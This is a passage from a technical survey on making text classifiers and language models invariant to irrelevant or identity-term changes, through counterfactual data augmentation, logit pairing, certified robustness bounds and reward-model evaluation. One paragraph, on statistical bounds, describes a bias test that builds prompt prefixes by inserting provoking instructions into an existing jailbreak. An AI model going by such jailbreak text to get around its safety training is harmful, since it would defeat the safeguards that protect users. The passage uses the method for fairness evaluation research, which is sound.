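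Averaging the size of each change, as in CausaLM's tests, would give 2 in this example. The same calculation would be misleading with RATE, because rewriting errors cancel only on average. If these errors randomly raise or lower the difference between two rewrites by 0.5, the average size of the difference is 0.5 even for a model that ignores length. Since the proof of Theorem 4.1 applies to each text separately, an evaluator could rewrite the same text many times and average the differences before taking the size. Rewriting each text 25 times would reduce the random error to a fifth, but the result would still depend on both assumptions.

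Splitting the data takes less work. Separate averages for explanations and yes-or-no questions would be +2 and −2, which would expose the problem, but the evaluator has to know which split to make. With the exclusive-or classifier, for example, a split unrelated to punctuation reveals nothing.

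## Training on counterfactually augmented data

Stress tests and rewrites evaluate a model without changing it. Developers can also add edited copies of texts, called counterfactually augmented data, to the training data. What a model learns from an edited copy depends on whether the edit changes the correct label.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

Suppose a developer replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review and adds the copy to the training data with the same star rating. The model can get a low loss on both reviews only if it predicts that rating whichever actor is named, so the copy directly trains invariance to this swap, at least for this review. *CoCoGEC* (2026) applies the idea to grammar correction by changing the words around an error without adding new errors. Other methods penalize any difference between the model's outputs for the two texts,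 without using the label. Garg and colleagues do this for identity terms, and Demir and colleagues do it for pairs of prompts.

Suppose an editor makes the negative review "The horror film was dull" positive by changing it to "The horror film was gripping". Training on both versions teaches the model that "dull" and "gripping" matter, since nothing else differs. It also weakens the link between "horror" and bad reviews. If 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative and editors add a copy of each with the sentiment reversed, 100 of the resulting 200 are negative, so "horror" by itself no longer predicts the label.

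But these pairs never show the model the same review with a different genre. In Eisenstein's terms, the edits have made "horror" uninformative, but a model can still react to an uninformative word. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, distinguish edits that keep the label, which make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes, from edits that reverse it, which make the model more sensitive to relevant ones.

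### Reviews that people edited

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews. Each revised review had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, some put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and some changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. This gave 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training and 488 for testing. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier and BERT.

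| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, about 3,400 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because they use the same number of reviews. Augmentation lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on revised ones. It raised the linear classifier's score on revised reviews by 33 points. When trained only on original reviews, the linear classifier associated "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones, but neither word remained important after training on the combined data.

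The gains on revised reviews probably overstate the benefit, since the same workers' habits shaped the training and test edits. BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Unedited texts give better evidence. With training sets of equal size, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

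For natural language inference, the workers started from pairs in SNLI and changed either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. A BERT model trained on 8,300 original pairs got 44.6% right when the premise had been revised. Training on an augmented set of the same size raised this to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. A model given only hypotheses got 60.2% of original pairs right after training on original data and 44.0% after training on augmented data. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.7%.

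### Swapping causal words for antonyms

The crowdwork cost $10,778. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to replace it with a program:

1. Train a classifier that uses only which words occur, and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each listed word, find the most similar sentence that has the opposite label and a different listed word in its place. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book".
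3. Keep the word as causal if the rest of the two sentences is similar enough, with a score above 0.95.
4. Replace causal words with antonyms throughout the training data, and reverse the labels.

Counterfactual augmentation turns "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me" and labels the new sentence positive. The original classifier gave "free" a weight of −1.41 because the word is common in bad reviews of Kindle books, and training with the new data weakened that weight to −0.92. The matching step was fairly precise, since people judged 27 of the 32 words it chose for IMDb to be causal.

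Classifiers trained only on original texts lost 10 to 37 points of accuracy when tested on reviews that people had edited. Wang and Culotta report that augmentation recovered 12 to 25 points when people listed the causal words or wrote the edits. The fully automatic version gained 5.5 to 13 points. The table shows accuracy in percent for full IMDb reviews and sentences from Kindle reviews.

| Added training texts | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
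|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonyms, causal words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Antonyms, causal words listed by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Edits written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

On the Kindle data, using the human word list raised performance by 20.6 points on edited sentences but lowered it by 13.6 points on original ones. That is a net loss for a shop whose incoming reviews resemble the originals. Antonyms are also much easier to find for sentiment than for most other labels.

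### A linear explanation

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small model to explain why such edits could work. It reduces a text to two numbers. The number x₁ stands for a causal feature, such as the opinion words, and x₂ for a non-causal one, such as the genre. They share a hidden cause z:

- z = u_z
- x₁ = bz + u₁
- x₂ = cz + u₂
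- y = ax₁ + u_y

The u terms are independent normal noise, with variances σ_z², σ₁², σ₂² and σ_y². A linear regression of y on both features gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight 0, so the model ignores genre without augmentation.

The result changes if the regression sees x₁ only through a noisy measurement with error variance σ_ε². Writing D = σ_z²(b²σ₂² + c²σ₁²) + σ₁²σ₂², the weights become

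β₁ = aD / (D + σ_ε²(c²σ_z² + σ₂²))

β₂ = abcσ_ε²σ_z² / (D + σ_ε²(c²σ_z² + σ₂²)).

If a, b, c and all the variances are 1, then D = 3, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.2. As the measurement error grows, β₁ falls towards 0 and β₂ rises towards 0.5. Genre gets a weight because it helps predict the opinion, which is measured with error. In the anti-causal version, where the label produces x₁, genre gets a weight even without measurement error, because x₁ doesn't fully reveal the label.

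Kaushik and colleagues compare editing to setting x₁ by hand. This removes the connection between z and x₁, so x₂ is no longer associated with y and its weight is zero, however noisy the measurement.

Real edits may not work as cleanly as an intervention. An editor who must avoid unnecessary changes may reverse a strong opinion only enough to change the label. In this invented example, labels are 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and x₂ is 1 for romance and −1 for horror.

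| Review | Opinion (x₁) | Genre (x₂) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, original | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Romance, edited | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Horror, original | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Horror, edited | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Genre is uncorrelated with the label, but the regression gives (2x₁ − x₂)/3, which fits all four labels exactly and puts a negative weight on romance. A romance review with a mildly positive opinion of 0.4 therefore scores −0.07 and is classified as negative. The edits have replaced one bias with the opposite one, because a romance review with a weak opinion is now more likely to be an edited negative one.

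Even when the weight on x₂ is zero, the result applies only loosely to neural models. In a linear model, zero weight means changing the genre never changes the prediction. A neural network has no single weight for genre and can use genre in some reviews but not in others. Measurement error is also only an analogy for the imperfect representations that networks learn, and Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative.

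The theory predicts that accuracy on new kinds of text will fall if random words replace the words that editors changed in the training data, and will fall less or even rise if random words replace the others. In a test of this prediction, replacing all the edited words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews by 28.7 points, while replacing all the others raised it by 1.5. BERT lost accuracy in both cases, by 31.4 and 13.6 points. The edited words therefore matter more to both models, although there are fewer of them in film reviews.

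### When the edits cover too little

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the hand-edited inference pairs helps models on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on either the 8,300 augmented pairs or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and measured accuracy on MNLI. The augmented pairs did no better than the ordinary ones. They did better than the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had started from, so the edits were useful as extra data. But if editing an old example takes about as long as writing a new one, as earlier work found, new examples are just as good.

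The augmented data's weak results are probably due to a lack of variety. Minimal edits repeat most of a sentence, and the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. On test pairs with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, which changes no label, models trained on the augmented set did worse than even those trained on only the 1,700 original pairs.

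Joshi and He explain such results with a linear model that has several causal features. If editors change all of them, regression on the augmented data gives the spurious features zero weight. If editors change only some, the causal features they leave unchanged appear equally often with both labels, as the spurious ones do, so the regression gives them zero weight too. Suppose editors turn every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing the verb, such as "eating" to "drinking". These edits give the model no evidence that changing "two children" to "three children" also matters.

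They prove that augmentation can be worse than none if the edited features carry too little of the causal signal. In one example from their model, all variances are 1, the causal and spurious signals are equally strong, and the edited features carry a quarter of the causal signal. On test data where the spurious features are uninformative, the mean squared distance from the ideal predictor is then 0.30 with augmentation and 0.17 without it.

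Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 natural language inference examples, half of them edits that only inserted words. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on ordinary data. On test pairs that editors had also made by inserting words, the model trained on edits got 79.3% right and the other got 74.9%. On pairs made by adding or removing negation, the model trained on edits did worse, with 55.0% against 69.3%. When Joshi and He covered more types of edit and kept the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose.

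The edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the augmented data than in the original data. On MNLI pairs that had such words but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with augmentation and 63.3% without it. Telling editors to avoid negation may not solve this because, as Feder and colleagues point out, the editors may find another shortcut.

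These results conflict less with the sentiment experiments than they seem to. A film review usually expresses its opinion many times, so reversing it forces the editor to change many of the relevant features, whereas changing one word is often enough to reverse an inference label. The benefit of augmentation also depends on the amount of data and the model. For inference, augmentation helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. It left BERT's accuracy on MNLI about the same (60.2% compared with 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%, perhaps because RoBERTa had already learned the edited features in its longer pre-training.

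### Counterfactuals written by language models

Automatic editing used to be much worse than human editing. Kaushik and colleagues used four earlier programs to reverse the sentiment of reviews, and BERT trained with these edits reached 61.8% to 78.4% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% from original reviews alone and 83.3% with human edits. Language models write more fluently and can make freer changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated loose rewrites instead of minimal edits, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on human edits.

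Recent results depend heavily on how developers filter the texts. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained models to judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Without augmentation, accuracy was 87.2% on ordinary tests and 62.8% on counterfactual pairs. Edits from a simple prompt raised these figures to 87.6% and 68.7%, and edits that also passed validation raised them to 88.4% and 74.6%. In *Macro* (2026), adding directly prompted counterfactuals lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two classification tasks, while adding counterfactuals from a model trained to write better ones raised accuracy on both. Ordinary fine-tuning had already produced most of the possible gain on these tasks.

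Another method aims the edits at known shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the word pairs most closely tied to one label and has a language model rewrite the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. This balances only the word pairs it has found. *CoBA* (2025) reports that augmented data built around one model's weaknesses may not help another model.

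Every such method requires knowing whether an edit changed the label. If an edit leaves the label unchanged but enters the training data with a new one, the model trains on a wrong label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge whether edits written by five others had changed the label, and compared their verdicts with those of 90 people. The verdicts varied by judge. The most reliable judges were independent of the model that wrote the edit and had no special training for the task, but even they differed considerably from the human participants.

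### What a low loss leaves open

Training minimizes the average loss over the texts the developer supplies, and this average can be low even if the loss on a few texts is high. The cross-entropy loss on one text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If p is 100% on 59 of every 60 texts and 5% on the other, the average loss is about 3/60 = 0.05.

The developer can find these failures by running the model on every copy. But neither the loss nor that check covers texts outside the set, such as a review that names an actor who wasn't used in the swaps.

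Training on edits that reverse the label can leave a classifier dependent on irrelevant context such as genre. For example, a classifier could follow the opinion words in any review that contains them, and otherwise predict "positive" for romances and "negative" for horror films. If every original and edited training review contains opinion words, its loss can be zero. But changing "romance" to "horror film" in "A romance set in Ohio" would still change its prediction, and no number of additional label-reversing edits to reviews with opinion words would correct that.

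The edited texts may also differ from the true counterfactuals, as Mouli and colleagues showed with sarcastic reviews. If so, a model that makes the same prediction for both texts in every training pair has learned to be invariant to the editor's changes, but not necessarily to the changes in the true counterfactuals.

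## Certifying invariance to swapped identity terms

A developer who trains on edited copies can check each copy, but not the texts outside the training set. A stronger claim is possible for identity terms because the developer can list them and knows exactly how each swap changes the text. For some models, this is enough to prove that no swap from the list changes the score by more than a stated amount.

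### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues start from a function Φ that generates edited copies of a text, and a tolerance ε. A classifier f meets their definition if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε for every text x and every copy x' in Φ(x).

Counterfactual token fairness is the case in which Φ swaps pairs of terms from a list. If the pair is "gay" and "straight", every "gay" in the comment becomes "straight" and every "straight" becomes "gay". With a list of 50 terms, a comment that names one of them has 49 swapped copies. A comment that names three different terms has 144, one for each pair that includes at least one of the three.

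Each copy swaps terms from only one pair. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, objects that this misses combined changes. If a sentence mentions a white man, single swaps produce a black man and a white woman but never a black woman. If the definition holds for every text, it still limits combined changes, though less tightly, because two successive swaps change the score by at most 2ε.

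### The experiment with 50 terms

Garg and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to detect toxicity on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They measured fairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. Of their 50 identity terms, they used 35 in training, held out 12, and kept three two-word phrases for evaluation.

They compared masking (which they call blindness), augmentation, and logit pairing. The logit g(x) is the log-odds that a comment x is toxic. For each training comment x, logit pairing picks one random swapped copy x' and adds λ|g(x) − g(x')| to the loss, so a larger λ penalizes differences more. The table shows the average change in score over all swaps, for non-toxic comments of at most ten tokens.

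| Method | 35 training terms | 12 held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Masking removes the gap for listed terms by construction but has almost no effect on the gap for other terms. Logit pairing reduced the gap on held-out terms the most, but only by about a sixth, and the reduction did not grow steadily with λ.

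The masked classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, so with a threshold of 0.5 it labels both harmless sentences toxic. It gave "Some people are Christian" only 0.16, because "Christian" was a held-out term. The difference in score between the "Jewish" and "Christian" versions of this sentence therefore grew from 0.24 with the baseline to 0.45. Logit pairing with λ = 5 scored all sentences of this form at 0.13 or 0.14, including the one about Christians.

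The definition limits the largest change, while the table reports averages. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence 0.1 with 49 of the terms and 0.9 with the fiftieth. Starting from one of the 49, the average change over all swaps is 0.8/49, or about 0.016, but the worst change is 0.8. If a comment has 34 possible swaps and an average gap of 0.002, no single swap can change its score by more than about 0.07. But 0.002 is also an average over comments, and a few comments could have much larger gaps.

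All the methods kept nearly the same overall accuracy. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model. Among comments that name identity groups, however, logit pairing with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, where the identity term itself helped make the comment toxic, so asymmetry explains about a third of these misses.

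Logit pairing also had mixed effects on group fairness. The average difference between groups in the share of non-toxic comments classified correctly fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference for toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

### Running every variant

For a single comment, the developer can run the classifier on every variant and subtract the lowest score from the highest. If the result is at most ε, no two variants' scores differ by more than ε. This takes 50 runs if the comment mentions one term. If it has three mentions and each can change independently, it takes 50³ = 125,000 runs, and five mentions would take more than 300 million. The check is exact and works for any model that returns the same score each time it runs on the same text, but the result applies only to that comment.

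Searching for bad variants without checking all of them is a poor substitute for checking every one. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on sentences from film reviews, allowing up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. A model trained on typos chosen by an attack called HotFlip classified 74.9% of sentences correctly when HotFlip chose the test typos, but only 25.8% correctly under every possible combination, of which a sentence could have as many as 1,436,026. Changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" reversed a prediction that HotFlip had failed to change.

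### A certificate for every comment

With a simple enough model, one calculation covers all comments. Consider a linear classifier with the logit

g(x) = b + Σ_t w_t n_t(x),

where n_t(x) is the number of times word t occurs in the comment. Replacing one mention of term a with a' changes the logit by w_a' − w_a, whatever the rest of the comment says, because the other words contribute the same amount to both versions. If w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights on the list, changing m mentions moves the logit by at most m(w_max − w_min). A comment with m mentions of the lowest-weighted term reaches this limit when they all become the highest-weighted one.

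Suppose the weights are 1.2 for "gay", 0.5 for "Muslim", −0.1 for "Christian" and −0.3 for "straight". One swap can then change the logit by at most 1.5, and the probability by at most a quarter of that, or 0.375, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Keeping the four weights within about 0.067 of one another guarantees ε = 0.05 for every comment with up to three mentions. Masking meets this condition because it makes the weights equal.

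The guarantee does not hold for a classifier that also counts pairs of words, since swapping "gay" for "straight" also replaces "gay people" with "straight people". The developer would have to include the weights of such pairs in the calculation. In a neural network, the effect of a term can depend on the whole comment, so there is no single weight to compare.

### Interval bounds for a neural network

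Interval bound propagation replaces each number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it for every variant of a comment. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, worked out the calculation for word swaps:

1. A network represents each word as a vector. For each coordinate, take the smallest and largest value among the words allowed at that position. These ranges form a box that contains all the words' vectors.
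2. Where the network computes a weighted sum, get the upper limit by combining positive weights with the upper limits of the inputs and negative weights with the lower limits. Do the reverse for the lower limit.
3. Where it applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), apply the function to both limits.
4. Where it multiplies two uncertain numbers, compute the four products of their limits and keep the smallest and largest.
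5. Continue to the output.

In this invented example, a comment has one identity term, either "Jewish" with the vector (1, 2) or "Muslim" with the vector (2, 1). The network has two hidden units, and the rest of the comment contributes nothing.

| Quantity | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| u₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| u₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
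| ReLU(u₁) | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| ReLU(u₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score = ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂) | 3 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

If the network flags comments with scores above 0, the interval proves that both versions get the same label. It also proves that their scores differ by at most 3, although the true difference is 1. The bound is loose partly because the box contains points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), which are not the vectors of any listed term. It is also loose because the calculation treats the two hidden units as unrelated, combining the lowest value of the first, which occurs only at (1, 1), with the highest value of the second, which occurs only at (2, 1).

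The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, however many variants there are. With three mentions, it covers all 125,000 variants at once by giving each mention its own box. If certification fails, either the network may be sensitive to a swap or the interval may be too wide.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Jia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews from IMDb in which up to eight similar words could replace almost any word. A typical review had about 10³¹ variants. They also trained networks to have good bounds by minimizing

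(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss over all variants,

where κ is between 0 and 1. They widened the boxes gradually during training. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews. The middle column shows how many reviews the network still classified correctly after a search for the most damaging substitutions, and the last column shows how many it provably classifies correctly in every variant.

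| Training | Correct after search | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To minimize the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a network gets right in every variant lies between the two columns. This range is narrow for the last network. For the network trained on random substitutions, it runs from 0.3% to 35.2%, so we can learn little about that network from the interval bounds alone. Minimizing the bound lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

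Certified accuracy also mixes invariance with correctness. A network that gives all variants of a review the same wrong label is invariant on that review, but the review counts as a failure. To certify only invariance to identity terms, a developer would check that the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, or that its width is at most ε.

An alternative is to give similar words a single shared vector, as masking does for identity terms. Jia and colleagues found that chains of similar words would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Masking identity terms avoids this problem because the list defines which terms count as interchangeable.

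Identity terms may also be harder for interval bounds because the width of a box depends on how far apart the words' vectors are, and the names of two religions may have less similar vectors than two synonyms. Huang and colleagues found that using word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together increased the share of sentences they could verify by up to 33.2 percentage points. Logit pairing also seems to make the vectors of identity terms more similar. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, their average cosine similarity was 0.87 with logit pairing and 0.25 without it, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. This would probably make a certificate easier to obtain.

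A box for each position allows every word to change at once, but a developer may want to limit the number of changes. To do this, Huang and colleagues start from the vectors of the original sentence and move δ times as far as each single substitution would. The region between the original and these points contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions. For example, when δ = 2, the combined effect of two substitutions, d₁ + d₂, is the average of 2d₁ and 2d₂. Compared with ordinary training, training on these bounds raised accuracy under exhaustive checking of up to three typos from 10.3% to 73.1%, but lowered accuracy on unedited sentences from 79.8% to 74.2%.

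### Bounding the difference between two runs

The intervals so far cover the variants of one comment. To cover many comments at once, the calculation has to allow for everything the rest of a comment might contribute. Suppose this contribution, c, ranges from −5 to 5. A hidden unit adds 1 to c if the comment says "Jewish" and 1.2 if it says "Muslim", then applies ReLU, and the score is twice the result.

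Bounding the two versions separately gives a score from 0 to 12 for "Jewish" and from 0 to 12.4 for "Muslim". Subtracting these intervals only shows that the difference is between −12 and 12.4, because it allows c = 5 in one version and c = −5 in the other, even though both versions share the rest of the comment. We can instead track the difference directly. Before the ReLU, it is exactly 0.2 because c cancels, as it did in the linear classifier's certificate. ReLU can shrink this difference but not enlarge it, so the difference after the ReLU is between 0 and 0.2. The scores therefore differ by at most 0.4.

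Researchers call this relational verification, because the property concerns how several runs of a network relate. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) reports that one earlier method verified each run independently, which is faster but less precise. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods that add a "relational neuron" for the difference between each pair of matching neurons and compute limits for it directly. If the largest possible difference in output is below a tolerance, the network is robust over the whole region of inputs covered by the calculation. When the swaps come from a list, this robustness is counterfactual token fairness for every comment in the region.

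Tracking the difference between two versions of a comment helps when they share something unknown, such as the rest of the comment or a second identity term that stays the same. It doesn't help with simple intervals for one comment whose listed terms all vary, because the width of the ordinary interval already bounds the difference between any two variants.

### Transformers

Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer adds slack. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to give any result for BERT. Attention makes this worse because it sets how much one word draws on another by multiplying numbers computed from each word, and a swap may change both factors.

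*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for transformers. It bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the relationships between quantities that intervals lose. For example, if q and k are both between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2q and also at most 2k. The bound that uses the smaller number is tighter.

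The 2020 algorithm always uses the first kind of limit. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two kinds as (1 − α)2q + α2k, which is a valid limit for any α between 0 and 1. They search for the values of α that give the tightest bound on the final output.

They tested the method on transformers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer model. A method is more useful if it can prove that larger changes to one word's vector are harmless. On six-layer models, the new method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 algorithm did. The models were about 82% to 83% accurate on sentences from film reviews and 91% accurate on Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues still say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

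Their certificate covers every vector within a certain distance of the original word's vector, so it applies to a swap from "Jewish" to "Muslim" only if the vector for "Muslim" lies within that distance. A distance large enough to include all 50 terms would also include many vectors that don't represent any word, and the network might change its prediction for one of those.

Lists can be easier to handle than regions. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies a single attention head, the component that computes a weighted average of information from other words. If word j has attention score s_j and contributes the value h_j, the head's output is

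Σ_j e^{s_j} h_j / Σ_j e^{s_j}.

This output can exceed a number r only if Σ_j e^{s_j}(h_j − r) can be positive. If the attending word is fixed, each term of this sum depends on only one other word, so the evaluator can choose the candidate that makes each term largest separately. For three mentions with 50 options each, the evaluator checks 150 candidates for each value of r instead of 125,000 combinations. Searching over r then gives the exact worst case. If the attending word can also change, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each of its candidates.

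Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when the words' vectors can vary anywhere within boxes, even for two words. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Replacing a list with a box, as interval methods do, can thus make an easy problem hard.

The exact method for lists doesn't extend directly to a whole transformer. After the first layer, each position mixes information from several words, so the inputs to the next attention head no longer vary independently over short lists. Ataei also developed approximate bounds for heads whose inputs vary within regions and tested them on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. The bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than the standard linear bounds, but each covers only one head.

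*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies properties of a network the size of GPT-2, including a form of invariance, but only on 1,280 fixed prompts and after replacing one of the network's mechanisms with a symbolic program. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

Certified defences against word substitution are still mostly limited to smaller models. The 2022 paper on causal intervention certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews, not much more than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reached in 2019, though the two may not have allowed the same substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) tests a new certified defence on convolutional and recurrent networks. None of these works provides a certificate for an unmodified language model of GPT-2's size, and current models are far larger.

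### Statistical bounds for language models

For large language models, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate how often swaps produce biased answers instead of proving that they never do. In their scheme, which *Lumos* describes, a judge compares the answers to prompts that share a random prefix. A program makes each prefix by inserting provoking instructions, each with a fixed probability, between the lines of an existing jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. If 10 of 100 prefixes produced biased answers, for example, an exact 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 5% to 18%. The evaluator needs only the model's answers, so the method works for models of any size, but the result covers only prefixes generated in the same way.

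### What the list leaves out

A swap certificate guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour on terms outside its list, such as the 12 held-out terms for which masking barely helped. Adding those 12 would extend the certificate, but people keep coining new names and insults for groups, so the list would still become incomplete.

Even with a complete list of identity terms, related words such as "church" and "temple" can reveal the group. Lohia swaps related words together, so that "She is going to church" also yields versions with "He" and "temple". This covers more of the ways a text can refer to a group, but each new kind of reference needs another rule.

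Longer lists can also require invariance where it would be a mistake. Lohia adds to the list words that an explanation method finds important to the prediction, and replaces them with antonyms. This turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman", and Lohia's method gives both sentences the same label. If the task is to detect sentiment, the new sentence's label is wrong. To be certified for that list, a classifier would have to ignore the difference between "polite" and "rude".

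Some listed terms have other meanings. "Straight" can describe a road and "black" a car, and replacing them with other identity terms produces nonsense. If a classifier's score changes on such a sentence, the certificate fails even though nobody has been treated unequally. Masking the word instead of swapping it removes information the classifier might need.

Swapping only one of two related words can also produce sentences that few people would write. In Lohia's example, a statue of Christ in a church becomes a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia filters out unrealistic sentences with grammar checkers and language models, and does not combine changes across independent clauses. These steps reduce the number of variants to test, but they weaken any proof based on those variants, because a neural network can react to a combination of terms in different clauses and real users may write sentences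 that the filter rejects.

A swap can also make a true sentence false. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" is true, but the same sentence about Christians is not. A toxicity classifier should treat both as harmless. But if a model that labels claims true or false is certified invariant to this swap, it must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

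## Invariance of open-ended answers

Flip rates and certificates need outputs that can match exactly, such as labels or scores, but free-text answers rarely do. If a woman and a man each ask a language model to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, the answers may rightly use different names and pronouns.

### Comparing behaviour instead of wording

Demir and colleagues turn their requirement of similar content and tone into a definition. Let x and x' be prompts that differ only in a demographic expression, and let Y be the model's answer. A function H extracts the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of Y. The model is invariant on this pair if, for every behaviour h,

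p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x').

The definition compares probabilities because a language model samples its answers. If the model recommends a fixed rate to the woman 70% of the time, it should recommend one to the man about 70% of the time, but any two individual answers can differ. The definition amounts to functional invariance of the model's distribution over behaviours, though it doesn't specify how much the probabilities may differ.

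Nobody can compute H in general, because no procedure lists the assumptions and tone of any given answer, and what counts as the same behaviour depends on the task. For example, "consider a fixed rate" and "choose a fixed rate" might count as the same recommendation in one task and as different recommendations in another. Demir and colleagues therefore use a reward model's score in place of H. If the reward depended only on what H extracts, prompts with the same distribution of behaviours would also have the same distribution of rewards.

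Equal rewards do not imply equivalent answers. The model could recommend fixed rates to women and variable rates to men, and the reward model could score both answers 6. Equal rewards are therefore at best necessary for invariance, and only if the reward model itself is unaffected by the demographic wording.

### Why ordinary reward training widens the gap

Skywork, the reward model Demir and colleagues used, gave different scores depending on the demographic group mentioned in the prompt. They had it score identical answers, none containing a demographic term, under both versions of each prompt. On average, an answer scored 0.243 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 higher when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

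Much of this difference cannot affect training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt does not change their training loss. Demir and colleagues then train the language model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's mean. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 for one prompt and 12, 14 and 16 for another become the same three numbers.

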